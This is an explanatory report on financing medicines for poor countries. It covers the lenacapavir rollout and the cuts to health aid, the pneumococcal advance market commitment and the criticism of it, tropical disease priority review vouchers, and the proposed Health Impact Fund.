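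The supply of lenacapavir is still small. By July 2026 nine African countries had received 191,620 doses, about 14% of what they planned to use that year, and nearly 66,000 people had started the drug, according to aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* (2026). Eswatini had to keep back 10,000 doses for people due their next injection. In Mozambique, fewer people started in the weeks before July because clinics were short of the drug and of testing supplies, even though demand had held up. UNAIDS put the number of recipients in the nine countries at 175,000 by October. In April the American government and the Global Fund raised their target from two million people to three million by the end of 2028, according to the Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026).

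Nobody outside the agreement knows what Gilead charges for these doses. HIV i-Base reports that the campaign group Health GAP objected to the secrecy, and that MSF objected to the limits Gilead placed on generic manufacturers. The objection to secrecy has some merit even if Gilead makes no profit, because other governments cannot tell whether their own price is reasonable.

The country list in the licences matters more. In 2024 Gilead left out Brazil, Argentina, Mexico and Peru, although volunteers in all four had taken part in its trials. These countries are too rich to qualify for the $40 version but too poor to buy the drug widely at anything near the American price. A company has good reason to exclude them, since allowing generics loses it few sales in Malawi but might lose it many in Brazil. Spillover without charity therefore tends to reach the poorest countries first and leave out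 people who are somewhat better off.

Donors' politics also affect who gets the drug. South Africa planned to give 345,000 injections in 2026, the most of the nine countries, but a US official said Washington did not intend to pay for any of them and would encourage South Africa to buy its own (The Public's Radio, *A breakthrough drug to prevent HIV, an unprecedented rollout*).

### The fall in health aid

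Lenacapavir arrived as the money for delivering it was shrinking. According to IHME, aid for health in poorer countries more than tripled in the first decade of the century and reached $80.3 billion in 2021, during the Covid-19 pandemic, but fell to $49.6 billion by 2024. Some of that fall was to be expected after the pandemic emergency, but deeper cuts followed when the United States, Britain, France and Germany reduced their aid budgets.

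IHME's July 2025 report estimated that health aid would fall by another 21% that year, to $39.1 billion, and that American aid would fall by 67%. These preliminary figures were based largely on announced cuts. *The State of Global Health Funding* (2026), published by Think Global Health, gives the institute's researchers' newer estimate of the overall fall, which is 12% in 2025 and a further 5% in 2026. Applied to the 2024 total, those percentages give about $44 billion and then $41 billion, roughly half the 2021 peak. Most of the revision seems to come from a higher estimate of American aid in 2025, which was less than $5 billion as implied by the first report and is about $8 billion as implied by the newer figures.

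HIV programmes depend on the United States more than most. Donor governments' spending on HIV in poorer countries fell by 25% in 2025, from $8.3 billion to $6.2 billion, the lowest since 2007, and KFF attributes the whole fall to the United States. Other donors gave the same total as the year before, but only half what they had given in 2011. The American share had risen from 59% to 74% in the meantime, so one government's change of policy could do great damage. Congress still approves HIV money at the old level, but it is unclear how much the administration will spend.

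After the United States froze $4.3 billion of PEPFAR funding in early 2025, programmes immediately laid off staff and suspended prevention work (Lenz, Varkonyi and colleagues, *EU R&I and Health Policy to Tackle Global Challenges*, 2025). Treatment held up better. In 2024, 77% of the 40 million people with HIV were receiving it, and the newest UNAIDS figures imply about 80%. Prevention was hit hardest, according to *Decades of gains against AIDS could unravel as HIV funding dries up* (UN News, republished by Global Issues, 2026). One would expect this if programmes with less money protected the patients they already had.

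UNAIDS still reports falling deaths from AIDS, but this is only mildly reassuring because people who lose treatment may take years to die, and people who catch HIV for lack of prevention take longer still. The figures needed to spot trouble early are also missing. PEPFAR used to publish detailed results every quarter, but the US government has released only three of the 24 months of data it has collected since 2025, according to Think Global Health's *World AIDS Day*.

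The large death tolls in the news come from models. One study led by ISGlobal, a research institute in Barcelona, estimated that a moderate cut in aid would lead to 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030. That projection is based on the relationship between aid and death rates over the past two decades, and it covers child health, malaria and other programmes as well as HIV. It is a reasonable warning about scale, but countries that lose aid may spend more of their own money, and a model based on years when aid was growing would not capture that well.

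Health spending rose in 49 of Africa's 54 countries, and governments in low-income countries increased their health spending per person by an average of 8% a year between 2024 and 2026. Total health spending per person in those countries still fell by 3% a year, because aid had been such a large part of it.

Despite the cuts, Indian factories can keep making HIV drugs even if donors give nothing more. Rich patients' demand paid for the research decades ago. But the drugs' $45 price is about what the poorest countries spend per person on all health care in a year, and treatment also requires nurses and blood tests. The invention could reach poor countries without charity, but getting the drugs to tens of millions of people before they died took both competition to lower the price and donors to pay it, and only the competition can be expected to continue without anyone's goodwill.

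## The advance commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine

HIV drugs could become cheap in poor countries because rich patients had already paid for the drugs' invention. For diseases without such patients, donors can try to create the demand themselves. One way to do this is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a future product at a set price if it meets a stated standard.

The first of these commitments opened in 2009 and offered $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007, WHO had estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Gavi, an organisation that pays for vaccines in poorer countries, ran the scheme.

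### Bargaining after the money is spent

An advance commitment adds money to a poor market and fixes the price before a company invests. The timing matters because of what economists call the hold-up problem.

Suppose a vaccine is worth $10 a dose to a donor who wants 100 million doses. Research and a factory cost $500 million, and each dose then costs $2 to make. The vaccine is worth developing, because its benefits exceed its total costs by $300 million. If the company invests before agreeing on a price, however, it has already spent the $500 million when bargaining begins, so it gains from any price above $2, while the donor gains from any price below $10. If they split the difference at $6, the company earns $400 million over its manufacturing costs and loses $100 million overall. A company that foresees this loss won't invest. If the donor had committed to paying $7.50 a dose before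 the company invested, the company would have made $50 million and the donor would still have gained $250 million.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, analyse this bargain formally. The donor in their model is altruistic, but the problem remains, because a charity that wants to vaccinate as many children as possible with its budget has good reason to press for a low price once the factory is built.

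The same fear limits the size of factories. A company with a finished vaccine may build enough capacity for its rich customers and little more, because a larger plant would weaken its bargaining position with buyers for the poor. A subsidy on each dose does not solve this, because a company with no competitors could eventually collect the whole fund with a small factory, and a larger one would only bring in the money sooner. Kremer and his co-authors therefore recommend tying the subsidy to the capacity a company promises.

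### From malaria to pneumococcus

Kremer published the idea in two papers around 2000, and he and the economist Rachel Glennerster developed it in their book *Strong Medicine* (2004). They had in mind diseases such as malaria, for which no vaccine existed. Donors would top up the price of a new vaccine that met a technical standard, provided the company kept its own price close to the cost of manufacture. If no company developed such a vaccine, the donors would pay nothing.

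In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, turned this into a detailed plan. It recommended commitments both for vaccines close to completion and for those still far from it. Light (2005), in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, thought this was poor advice to governments. Under the plan, donors would promise companies as much revenue as they earn from a major Western drug.

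The two kinds of target call for different things from a donor, as Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain in a review of the scheme's first decade:

| | Distant target | Target close to completion |
|---|---|---|
| What the money has to bring about | Research | Enough factory capacity |
| What companies know better than the donor | Whether the science is likely to work | What the vaccine costs to make |
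| How well the donor can describe the product | Poorly, years in advance | Well, from published trials |

When a vaccine is still years away, making each country pay a small part of the price helps test whether countries still want the vaccine once it is ready. If genetic engineers had wiped out the mosquitoes that carry malaria by then, countries would not order a malaria vaccine and the donors would keep their money. A vaccine already in late trials hardly needs this test.

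The donors chose a product that was nearly finished. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but it was designed for the strains common in rich countries. Vaccines covering the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and his co-authors, who all sat on the expert group that helped design the scheme, see political reasons for such choices. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than those with an early idea, and politicians prefer successes that come while they are in office.

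Italy pledged the most, $635 million, followed by Britain with $485 million and Canada with $200 million, according to Gavi's *How the pneumococcal AMC works*. Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation supplied the remaining $180 million.

### The terms of the contract

Gavi and the World Bank signed the offer to companies in June 2009. Gavi's *Deed of Amendment and Restatement* (2011) contains the revised terms.

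A company first had to show that its vaccine met the standard. The vaccine had to cover the strains that cause at least 60% of serious infections in the target region, including three that are especially common in poor countries. It had to be suitable for babies from six weeks old and require no more than three doses in their first year. It also had to keep for two years in an ordinary refrigerator, and WHO had to approve its quality. An independent committee decided whether a product qualified. The committee could relax the standard if no manufacturer could meet it in time, but could not make it stricter. This protected companies that had already invested from a buyer raising the requirements.

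The price had two stages. A company received $7 a dose for its early deliveries. Gavi and the recipient country paid up to $3.50 of this, with the country's share starting at $0.20, and the donors' fund paid the rest. After a company used up its share of the fund, it had to keep supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose, the "tail price". The committee could raise this ceiling for inflation or for costly new regulations.

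Gavi aimed to secure 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched its share of that target. A company that promised 20 million doses a year, for example, was entitled to 10% of the money. This rule prevented a company with a small factory from collecting the whole fund.

In return, a company had to offer at least 10 million doses a year for at least ten years, and it had up to five years to build the capacity. UNICEF, which placed the orders on Gavi's behalf, guaranteed to buy only 20% of a company's annual commitment in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. After that it had no obligation to buy anything, so companies still bore much of the risk that countries would not want the vaccine.

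Without a penalty, a company would have gained the most by taking the early subsidy and then no longer supplying cheap doses. The contract therefore required a defaulting supplier to repay the subsidy in proportion to the doses it still owed, and to cover the extra cost of buying them elsewhere. If UNICEF could not find replacements, the supplier had to return the entire subsidy.

Companies needed to trust that the donors would still pay years later, so the donors made their promise much more binding than a politician's announcement. They gave their money to the World Bank under binding grant agreements, and the Bank contracted to pay out up to $1.5 billion. English law governed the contract, and arbitrators in The Hague would settle any disputes.

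### What GSK was due for 30 million doses a year

In March 2010, GSK promised 30 million doses a year from 2012, for up to ten years. Gavi's *1st supply agreements* gives the quantities and prices, from which the full payment can be worked out:

| GSK's first agreement | |
|---|---|
| Share of the 200 million target | 15% |
| Subsidy (15% of $1.5 billion) | $225 million |
| Doses that earn the extra $3.50 | 64 million |
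| Total doses over ten years | 300 million |
| Revenue from the $3.50 tail price | $1,050 million |
| Total revenue with the subsidy | $1,275 million |
| Average revenue per dose | $4.25 |

At full production, GSK would use up the subsidy in a little over two years and then supply the vaccine at half the initial price for nearly eight more years. UNICEF guaranteed purchases of 13.5 million doses, worth $94.5 million, or about 7% of the total. GSK's actual revenue per dose was somewhat lower than the table implies, because it cut its tail price to $3.05 starting in 2017.

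That same week, the American company Pfizer signed an agreement for the same quantity at the same price. Both companies signed further agreements in 2011 and 2013, and Pfizer signed another in 2018.

### Uptake compared with the rotavirus vaccine

By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries had the vaccine, and companies were supplying more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. In 2018 nearly half the children in eligible countries received the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage would have been higher if India, which began only in 2017 and in five states, had joined earlier.

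Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, saving a year of healthy life cost $83, which is very good value even by the standards of poor countries. These figures measure the benefits of the vaccine, but some children would have received it without an advance commitment. Nobody knows how many, because Gavi could have bought pneumococcal vaccine with its ordinary budget.

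To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and his co-authors compared pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. For each vaccine, they divided coverage in Gavi's countries by coverage worldwide, and tracked this ratio from the year they count as the vaccine's introduction. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus vaccine. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse, which suggests that companies expanded their factories for pneumococcal vaccine more quickly.

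If pneumococcal vaccine had spread at the slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. With three doses per child and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, the loss would have been more than 12 million healthy years.

A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence of the commitment's effect, because the two vaccines could have spread at different speeds for many other reasons, such as how urgent health ministries thought each disease was. Kremer and his co-authors did have sensible reasons for picking rotavirus from six possible vaccines, since three of the others were old products, one was little used in rich countries and one was for older children.

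The result also depends on the starting date. The comparison counts pneumococcal vaccine from 2008, although the first version went on sale in 2000, and starting in 2000 would make its spread look much slower. There is a case for the later date, because the original version did not suit poor countries well. The comparison also measures coverage against the world average, which was easier for Gavi's countries to reach because middle-income countries outside the scheme faced high prices and adopted the vaccine slowly. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of the paper, calls for checks on how robust the estimates are.

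*Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis* compares access to the newer pneumococcal vaccines with access to the original. In the first three years of the scheme, about twice as many high-income as low-income countries had the newer vaccines, while the ratio for the original had been nearly nine to one. This too suggests faster access, although Gavi's ordinary spending could explain part of the change. The commitment probably sped up vaccination, but 67 million is a rough guess at how much.

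### Money for two large companies

MSF wanted poor children to have the vaccine but thought the donors had made a bad bargain. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) objects first to the choice of disease, arguing that poor countries lacked the vaccine because it was expensive and that other manufacturers had begun developing their versions before the commitment existed. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* likewise notes that GSK and Pfizer brought out their vaccines just before the commitment was launched.

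The contract lists faster development as the scheme's first aim, but there is little sign that the scheme achieved it. Its defenders answer that poor countries lacked factory capacity, so the scheme was right to pay for it. This is a good defence of the scheme, but it doesn't show that a promised market produces new inventions. According to MSF, Pfizer and GSK had sold $56 billion worth of pneumococcal vaccine worldwide by 2020. Rich buyers had made these vaccines worth inventing, much as they had with HIV drugs, and the donors' subsidy equalled about 2% of those sales.

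The two companies also received most of the fund:

| Recipient | Annual commitment (million doses) | Subsidy ($ million) | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 93 | 697.5 | 46.5% |
| GSK | 72 | 540 | 36% |
| Serum Institute of India | 10 | 75 | 5% |
| Not allocated | | 187.5 | 12.5% |

The Serum Institute, a large Indian manufacturer, signed its agreement in June 2020, more than a decade after the launch. Its executive director told a reporter that he had always expected "maybe a few crumbs left for us". Two days after the signing, donors moved the unallocated money to a new fund for Covid-19 vaccines (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*). MSF also complains that the contract did nothing to make Pfizer and GSK share their technology with manufacturers in poorer countries.

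In each of the first four rounds, UNICEF ordered less than Gavi's long-term forecast of demand so that some of the subsidy would remain for later entrants. The Serum Institute's price of $2 a dose was 31% below the previous lowest price, and Kremer and his co-authors think the reserved money may have encouraged it to enter. But its vaccine also received substantial push funding, so it is not clear how much the promise of a subsidy mattered.

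Some children may have missed vaccination because orders were held back. MSF reports that shortages between 2012 and 2014 reached 29 million doses, delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries and left an estimated 26 million children without access. MSF blames low forecasts and companies that built only the capacity they had promised. UNICEF's decision to hold back orders could have worsened the shortages, since companies had less reason to build capacity for orders they had not received. Kremer and his co-authors accept that offering the whole fund sooner might have produced larger health benefits up to that point. They see any such loss as necessary to attract a third supplier, which should bring lasting competition.

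### Was the vaccine too expensive?

At $7 a dose, a full course cost $21 per child, and after the subsidy ran out it cost $10.50. MSF argues that too few of the designers had experience of the vaccine industry, and that they set these prices without knowing enough about the companies' costs. It points out that Pfizer and GSK lowered their prices by only about 15% over the decade. *Risky business*, an article on the financing of vaccines for poor countries, notes that the companies' manufacturing costs are still confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate their profit.

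Kremer and his co-authors reply that a donor needs to know a company's reservation value, the lowest price at which it would agree to take part, rather than its manufacturing cost. The reservation value may be well above the cost of making a dose, because the company also has to pay for new factories and may worry that richer customers will see the low price and demand a discount. The US government was paying $137 a dose in 2019, and lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more, so GSK and Pfizer had a lot of revenue to protect.

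The donor does not know the reservation value, and mistakes in the two directions have unequal consequences. Paying too much wastes some money, but offering too little may leave children without a vaccine. Kremer and his co-authors calculate how much risk of refusal a donor should accept in order to pay $2 a dose instead of $3.50. In their calculation, a dose saves 0.063 healthy years. At the lower price it costs the donor $3.55, including the average subsidy and delivery, and subtracting the country's contribution. Let h be the healthy years that a dollar would buy if the donor spent it on something else. Offering $2 is worthwhile only if

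chance of refusal × (0.063 − 3.55h) ≤ 1.50h

The right side is the health the donor could buy with the $1.50 saved on each dose. The left side is the expected loss if the companies walk away. The answer depends on how good the alternative is:

| Cost of a healthy year from the alternative | Highest acceptable chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25.4% |

The first row uses average income per person in Gavi's countries, which was WHO's threshold for a "highly cost-effective" measure. On that assumption, even a 2% chance of losing the vaccine would justify the higher price.

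This is a strong argument for paying generously if the donor has nothing much better to buy, but Gavi may well have had better ways to save children. Pneumococcal vaccine took up about 43% of its vaccine spending from 2016 to 2020, according to *Development strategy and lessons learned for a 10-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccine (PNEUMOSIL®)*, and was among the most expensive of the dozen vaccines Gavi supported. By the same formula, if Gavi could have saved a healthy year elsewhere for about $80, roughly what the pneumococcal programme itself cost, it should have accepted almost any risk to get the lower price.

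Kremer and his co-authors also concede that the donors could probably have paid less. Both companies kept supplying the vaccine as the tail price fell to around $3, although one probably had much higher manufacturing costs than the other. At least one would likely have accepted a lower price from the start. This was harder to see in 2009, when the donors had no third supplier.

The low price applied only within the scheme. According to MSF, Pfizer and GSK charged as much as $80 per child in middle-income countries that were too rich for Gavi's support, and many of those countries did not introduce the vaccine. Including them could have saved more lives, but the companies hoped to sell there at a profit and might have demanded a higher price from everyone. As with lenacapavir, the companies accepted low prices most readily where they had few sales to lose. Countries that become too rich for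 Gavi's support also lose its help with the cost.

### Promises for products that do not exist

No advance market commitment has yet led to a vaccine or drug that was far from completion when the commitment was made. WHO recommended the first malaria vaccine in 2021, but grants and the manufacturer's own money had paid for its development. Kremer's original idea, that a large enough promise to buy would make companies begin research they would not otherwise do, is therefore still untested.

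Such a promise would have to be very large. If a donor offered $1.5 billion for a new vaccine and a company had the usual 12% chance of success in clinical trials, the offer would be worth only $180 million to the company on average, even if the whole sum were profit. With a ten-year wait and interest at 10% a year, its present value would be about $70 million. A project that has not reached clinical trials has a lower chance of success and a longer wait. The companies making pneumococcal vaccine, by contrast, had nearly finished products and could expect their money within a few years.

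A donor with a distant target also has to decide how many suppliers to reward. Reserving money for later entrants, as Gavi did, encourages competition and protects against supply interruptions. But it reduces the reward for the first supplier to succeed, and this donor most needs a first success. Kremer and Glennerster would have concentrated the reward on a single supplier and relied on the contract to keep its price low. The contract would then have to still work decades after it was signed, for a product nobody could describe exactly at the time.

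*Market-driven, value-based, advance commitment (MVAC)*, from 2020, proposes adapting the idea to a new combination of tuberculosis drugs whose likely ingredients were still at an early stage. The buyers would be Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, which have many tuberculosis patients and considerable purchasing power. They would help write the treatment's specification, and each would pay a price based on the treatment's value and on what it could afford, with less for a product that met only part of the specification. Because these countries have money to spend, the plan could rely less on charity than the pneumococcal scheme did. It would not work for sleeping sickness or river blindness, whose patients live almost entirely in countries with much less to spend.

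More recent money has also gone to products that already exist. The Gates Foundation's sales guarantee of 2025, for example, was for generic lenacapavir.

Kremer and his co-authors suggest launching several smaller commitments together, some for products close to completion and some for distant ones. Early successes would give politicians something to show for their support while the harder research continued. Because donors pay only for products that meet the standard, adding a distant target would cost them little if it failed. Companies would still have to believe that donors would pay if it succeeded.

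## Review vouchers and payment by health gain

Donors had to set aside $1.5 billion before the pneumococcal commitment could open. In 2007 the US Congress created a reward for developing medicines for tropical diseases, and this reward needed no such fund. A developer that wins FDA approval for a drug or vaccine against a listed tropical disease receives a priority review voucher, which entitles the holder to have any other drug reviewed in about six months instead of the usual ten. The developer can use the voucher or sell it. The Health Impact Fund, which is still a proposal, would use government money to pay companies for the health gains their medicines produce.

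### Why companies pay for speed

The voucher was the idea of Ridley, Grabowski and Moe, three academics at Duke University. Their 2006 paper, *Developing Drugs For Developing Countries*, estimated that it would be worth $322 million to the maker of a drug in the top tenth by sales. They put the present value of such a drug's profits at $2.92 billion and used an interest rate of 11%, so receiving the money a year sooner would be worth roughly 11% of it. They assumed a voucher would save a full year because the FDA then took about 18 months over a standard review. Under the present deadlines a voucher saves four months, and the same calculation gives about $100 million.

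Faster review can also bring in sales that the company would otherwise never make. Besides the time value of money, Duke University's page on the vouchers lists the chance to reach the market before a rival and to sell for longer before the patent expires. In 2016 Gilead, the company behind lenacapavir, paid $290 million for a voucher and used it on Biktarvy, an HIV pill. According to *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (Gosnell, Hu and colleagues, 2023), Biktarvy brought in $10.4 billion in 2022, or about $3.5 billion every four months. The benefit is not guaranteed, since the FDA can still reject the drug, as it did when Novartis used the first tropical disease voucher.

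Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018) report in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development* that vouchers have sold for between $67.5 million and $350 million. The price depends on how many are for sale. Congress extended the scheme to rare childhood diseases in 2012 and to defences against threats such as bioterrorism in 2016, and by the late 2010s the price had settled at around $100 million.

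### A reward that other patients pay for

Companies that buy vouchers pay for them out of expected sales to people who mostly don't have the tropical disease. For Gilead, the buyers were HIV patients and their insurers. Novo Nordisk bought two tropical vouchers and used one on Rybelsus, a diabetes pill. Congress in effect created a spillover by law, tying a reward for treating poor patients to demand from rich ones.

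Researchers disagree about how much this costs the rich patients. Ridley and colleagues argued that these patients gain because they get a useful drug sooner. US law usually extends a patent to make up for time lost in review, so an earlier launch would normally mean an earlier generic too. In *The priority review voucher*, Olliaro and Torreele (2024) object that vouchers prolong monopoly pricing at the expense of patients and taxpayers. Either side can be right about a particular drug, depending on whether an earlier launch makes its patent expire earlier.

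A more basic weakness is that the size of the reward does not depend on the tropical disease. A voucher for a drug that saves a million lives sells for the same price as one for a drug that hardly anybody uses. The profit on an unrelated product sets the price, so vouchers are worth most when medicines in rich countries are expensive.

The reward is also small for a company developing a drug from scratch. In the invented example of the development rule, the project for the disease of the poor was $144 million short, and a 12% chance of a $200 million voucher would add only $24 million. The return is much better for a company that already owns a drug known to work, because it has little left to spend and a high chance of approval. Vouchers are therefore likely to attract the owners of old drugs.

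### Old drugs

They did. Goh, Outterson and Kesselheim (2026), in *Priority without progress*, examined all 14 tropical vouchers awarded between 2007 and 2024. Half went to products that were already approved or in use in a country with the disease. The five oldest were:

| Drug | Disease | First approved or used | US approval | What happened to the voucher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nifurtimox | Chagas disease | About 1970 | 2020 | Not known |
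| Benznidazole | Chagas disease | 1971 | 2017 | Sold to Novo Nordisk |
| Triclabendazole | Liver fluke | 1986 | 2019 | Novartis used it on a multiple sclerosis drug |
| Artemether-lumefantrine | Malaria | 1999 | 2009 | Novartis used it on a drug that the FDA rejected |
| Miltefosine | Leishmaniasis | 2002 | 2014 | Sold to Gilead for $125 million |

Miltefosine is the most criticised case. A WHO research programme and a German company developed it for leishmaniasis in the 1990s, partly with public money. Paladin Labs bought the drug in 2008 for $8.5 million. Knight Therapeutics, which Paladin's former chief executive had founded, collected the existing studies, obtained US approval and sold the voucher for $125 million. Knight's finance chief put the cost of approval at about $10 million. Goh and colleagues found no sign that the voucher money relieved the drug's chronic shortages. Health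 programmes in Asia had faced minimum orders of up to 200,000 capsules.

David Ridley, one of the voucher's inventors, told Gosnell and colleagues that this was the only case he could think of in which most of the value went to the company instead of patients. Vaxchora, a cholera vaccine for Western travellers, appears to be another. Olliaro and Torreele say it is of no use in countries where cholera is common, yet Gilead bought its voucher for $290 million, the highest known price for a tropical disease voucher. Gosnell and colleagues are highly confident that the whole sum went to the seller's shareholders, although they also cite a report that the money supported work on other vaccines.

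Approving an old drug can still help patients in the United States, where some 300,000 people carry the Chagas parasite. But the number obtaining benznidazole there rose only from fewer than five a month to 13. Vouchers for old drugs should become rarer, because applicants must now submit at least one new clinical study and certify that they had not used that study to seek approval in certain other countries before the scheme began. Gosnell and colleagues also think companies have probably used up most of the opportunities.

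### New drugs, and whether they reach patients

The strongest example in the voucher's favour is moxidectin, the second new drug for river blindness. Its commercial partner withdrew in 2011. Medicines Development for Global Health, an Australian non-profit, took the drug over and raised $13 million from an investment fund on the prospect of a future voucher. Its chief executive, Mark Sullivan, said the money was a direct result of the voucher's value, and that investors' doubts eased only after two other vouchers had sold. The voucher came with US approval in 2018. Its proceeds repaid investors and helped fund further trials that WHO required, but were not enough to subsidise supply. As of 2023, Gosnell and colleagues believed nobody had yet shipped the drug to patients.

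The voucher may also have saved bedaquiline, a tuberculosis drug from Johnson & Johnson. An unnamed source in the company said that after phase 2 trials some managers wanted to drop the drug for more profitable projects, and its supporters cited the voucher as a reason to continue. Patients in more than 150 countries have since received about 800,000 courses, though campaigners spent years pressing for a lower price.

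Government auditors asked seven companies and other sponsors whether vouchers had influenced their decisions. All seven said yes, but only one called the voucher pivotal. Their answers are modest support, because the scheme rewards them and they had a reason to speak well of it. Olliaro and Torreele think DNDi would probably have developed fexinidazole and its children's version of benznidazole without a voucher.

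The original proposal required a developer to give up its patent rights and find at least one manufacturer, but the programme requires neither. As the MSF Access Campaign pointed out, a company could receive its voucher without registering the medicine in the countries that need it. The pneumococcal commitment paid for each dose delivered, whereas a voucher rewards FDA approval. Ridley (2017), in *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher*, accepts that the scheme does not ensure access and wants Congress to require an access plan.

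Gosnell and colleagues could estimate use for only seven of the rewarded products. Supply of three exceeded 100 courses for every 1,000 cases. Supply of the dengue vaccine Dengvaxia, which had safety problems, was less than one course for every 1,000 people at risk.

### Effect on the research pipeline

If vouchers work, more drugs for neglected tropical diseases should have entered development after 2007. A 2017 study by Jain and colleagues, which Gosnell and colleagues review, found that 32 new products for these diseases entered human trials from 2000 to 2007 and 34 from 2008 to 2014. Their share of all such trials fell from 1.9% to 1.5%. But the second period was a year shorter, so the number per year rose slightly, from four to nearly five.

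Kerr and colleagues, who worked at the FDA, included projects that had not yet reached human trials and found more favourable results. New projects for the more common tropical diseases rose from 21 per year before the scheme to 53 per year after it, and those for the rarer ones rose from 2 to 12. But research on other infections grew at the same time, and the Gates Foundation and other donors were paying for tropical disease research. Of the 523 projects begun since the scheme started, 85% had failed or not yet reached human trials.

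Aerts, Barrenho and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of the Priority Review Voucher on Research and Development*, tried to separate the voucher's effect from these other causes. They compared trials for tropical diseases with trials for heart disease, diabetes, lung cancer and stroke. Only trials in the American registry could count towards a voucher, so if the voucher worked, tropical disease trials should have increased relative to the others by more in that registry than in other countries' registries. The estimated effect was 0.41 extra trials a year for each disease, with a standard error of 0.40. This is statistically indistinguishable from zero but too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, and most of the diseases had only two years of data from before the scheme.

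Together the studies suggest that vouchers have a small effect at best, which is about what we would expect from the size of the reward. A voucher can persuade a developer to finish a promising drug, but it is seldom large enough to persuade one to start. The evidence is better that vouchers helped move drugs for rare childhood diseases from the first phase of trials to the second. Companies can charge high prices for those drugs, so the voucher adds to a market that already exists.

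### The programme in late 2026

The tropical scheme has no expiry date and will continue unless Congress repeals it. Goh and colleagues recommended repeal in January 2026. If the scheme stays, they would tie vouchers to fair prices and to registration in the countries where patients live. Legislators have little financial reason to act, since the scheme needs no money from the budget. The FDA charges the voucher holder an extra fee for the faster review, set at $1,962,472 for fiscal year 2026.

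Voucher prices have recovered because supply shrank after Congress let the childhood-disease scheme lapse in late 2024. In 2025, the Danish company Bavarian Nordic sold a tropical-disease voucher, earned with a vaccine against the mosquito-borne disease chikungunya, for $160 million (Fierce Pharma, *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising*). Congress revived the childhood scheme on February 3, 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program*, 2026). One voucher sold for $205 million later that month and another for $180 million in April, according to Fierce Pharma. If the revived scheme produces many more vouchers, the reward for tropical drugs will probably fall again.

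The FDA has reportedly shelved a scheme with a similar name to the tropical disease voucher programme but separate from it. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) describes vouchers for drugs that matched national priorities. Companies could not sell these vouchers.

### How the Health Impact Fund would work

The economist Aidan Hollis and the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a Health Impact Fund that would reward companies directly for improving health. A company could register a new medicine, or a new use for an old one, with the fund instead of selling it in the usual way. Under the terms described in *One step forward, one step sideways?*, the company would have to sell the medicine wherever people needed it, at the lowest feasible price given the cost of making and distributing it. In return, the fund would pay the company every year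 for ten years from a fixed pool, based on the medicine's effect on health worldwide. After that, the company would have to license generic manufacturers for free.

The fund might measure health in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year of illness as less. In an invented example, the pool pays out $6 billion in a year and companies have registered three drugs:

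| Invented example | Patients treated | Healthy years gained per patient | Total healthy years | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease of the poor | 10,000,000 | 0.3 | 3,000,000 | $4.5 billion |
| Disease found everywhere | 4,500,000 | 0.2 | 900,000 | $1.35 billion |
| Rare disease of the rich | 20,000 | 5 | 100,000 | $150 million |
| Total | | | 4,000,000 | $6 billion |

Each healthy year earns $1,500. If a fourth drug added two million healthy years, the rate would drop to $1,000 and the drug for the poor would earn $3 billion. Companies would be more likely to register when the rate was high than when it was low. The proposal also sets a maximum payment per healthy year, so that a few weak drugs could not share the whole pool.

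The fund would pay the same amount for each healthy year gained, whoever gained it. This would replace the Negishi weights of an ordinary market, which grow with wealth, with health weights. Research would then depend directly on the number of patients and the severity of their illness.

This would apply only to drugs that companies chose to register. In the development rule example, 20,000 rich patients offered a margin of $2 billion, and the maker of their drug would be unlikely to give that up for $150 million a year. The fund would attract drugs for large numbers of poor patients and leave expensive drugs to the market. It would still depend on purchasing power, because governments would have to finance it.

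### Measuring the gain and finding the money

The fund's supporters concede that no measurement of health worldwide would be perfectly accurate, according to *The Health Impact Fund*, a 2021 article on the scheme. Clinical trials show how well a drug works under supervision, but the fund would also need to know how many people took it properly and what would have happened to them without it, often in places with poor medical records. Companies would have billions of dollars at stake in these estimates.

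Even a well-measured health gain may have several causes. Patients take the tuberculosis drug pretomanid with bedaquiline and linezolid, so any division of credit for a cure among the three would be partly arbitrary. River blindness declined because of insecticide, ivermectin tablets and the villagers who handed them out, but only the maker of the tablets would have a product to register.

Despite these serious problems, the fund is at least as good as the alternatives at rewarding health. Sales revenue is a very poor measure of a drug's benefit to people who cannot pay, and the price of a review voucher doesn't measure it at all. Even a rough estimate of health gain could steer companies towards much better choices.

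Persuading governments to pay would be harder, because each would be tempted to let others contribute when its citizens could buy the medicines at cost either way. A company starting research today would also have to trust a promise lasting two decades, since it might need ten years to finish a drug and would then collect payments for another ten. It could not know how many rivals would share the pool.

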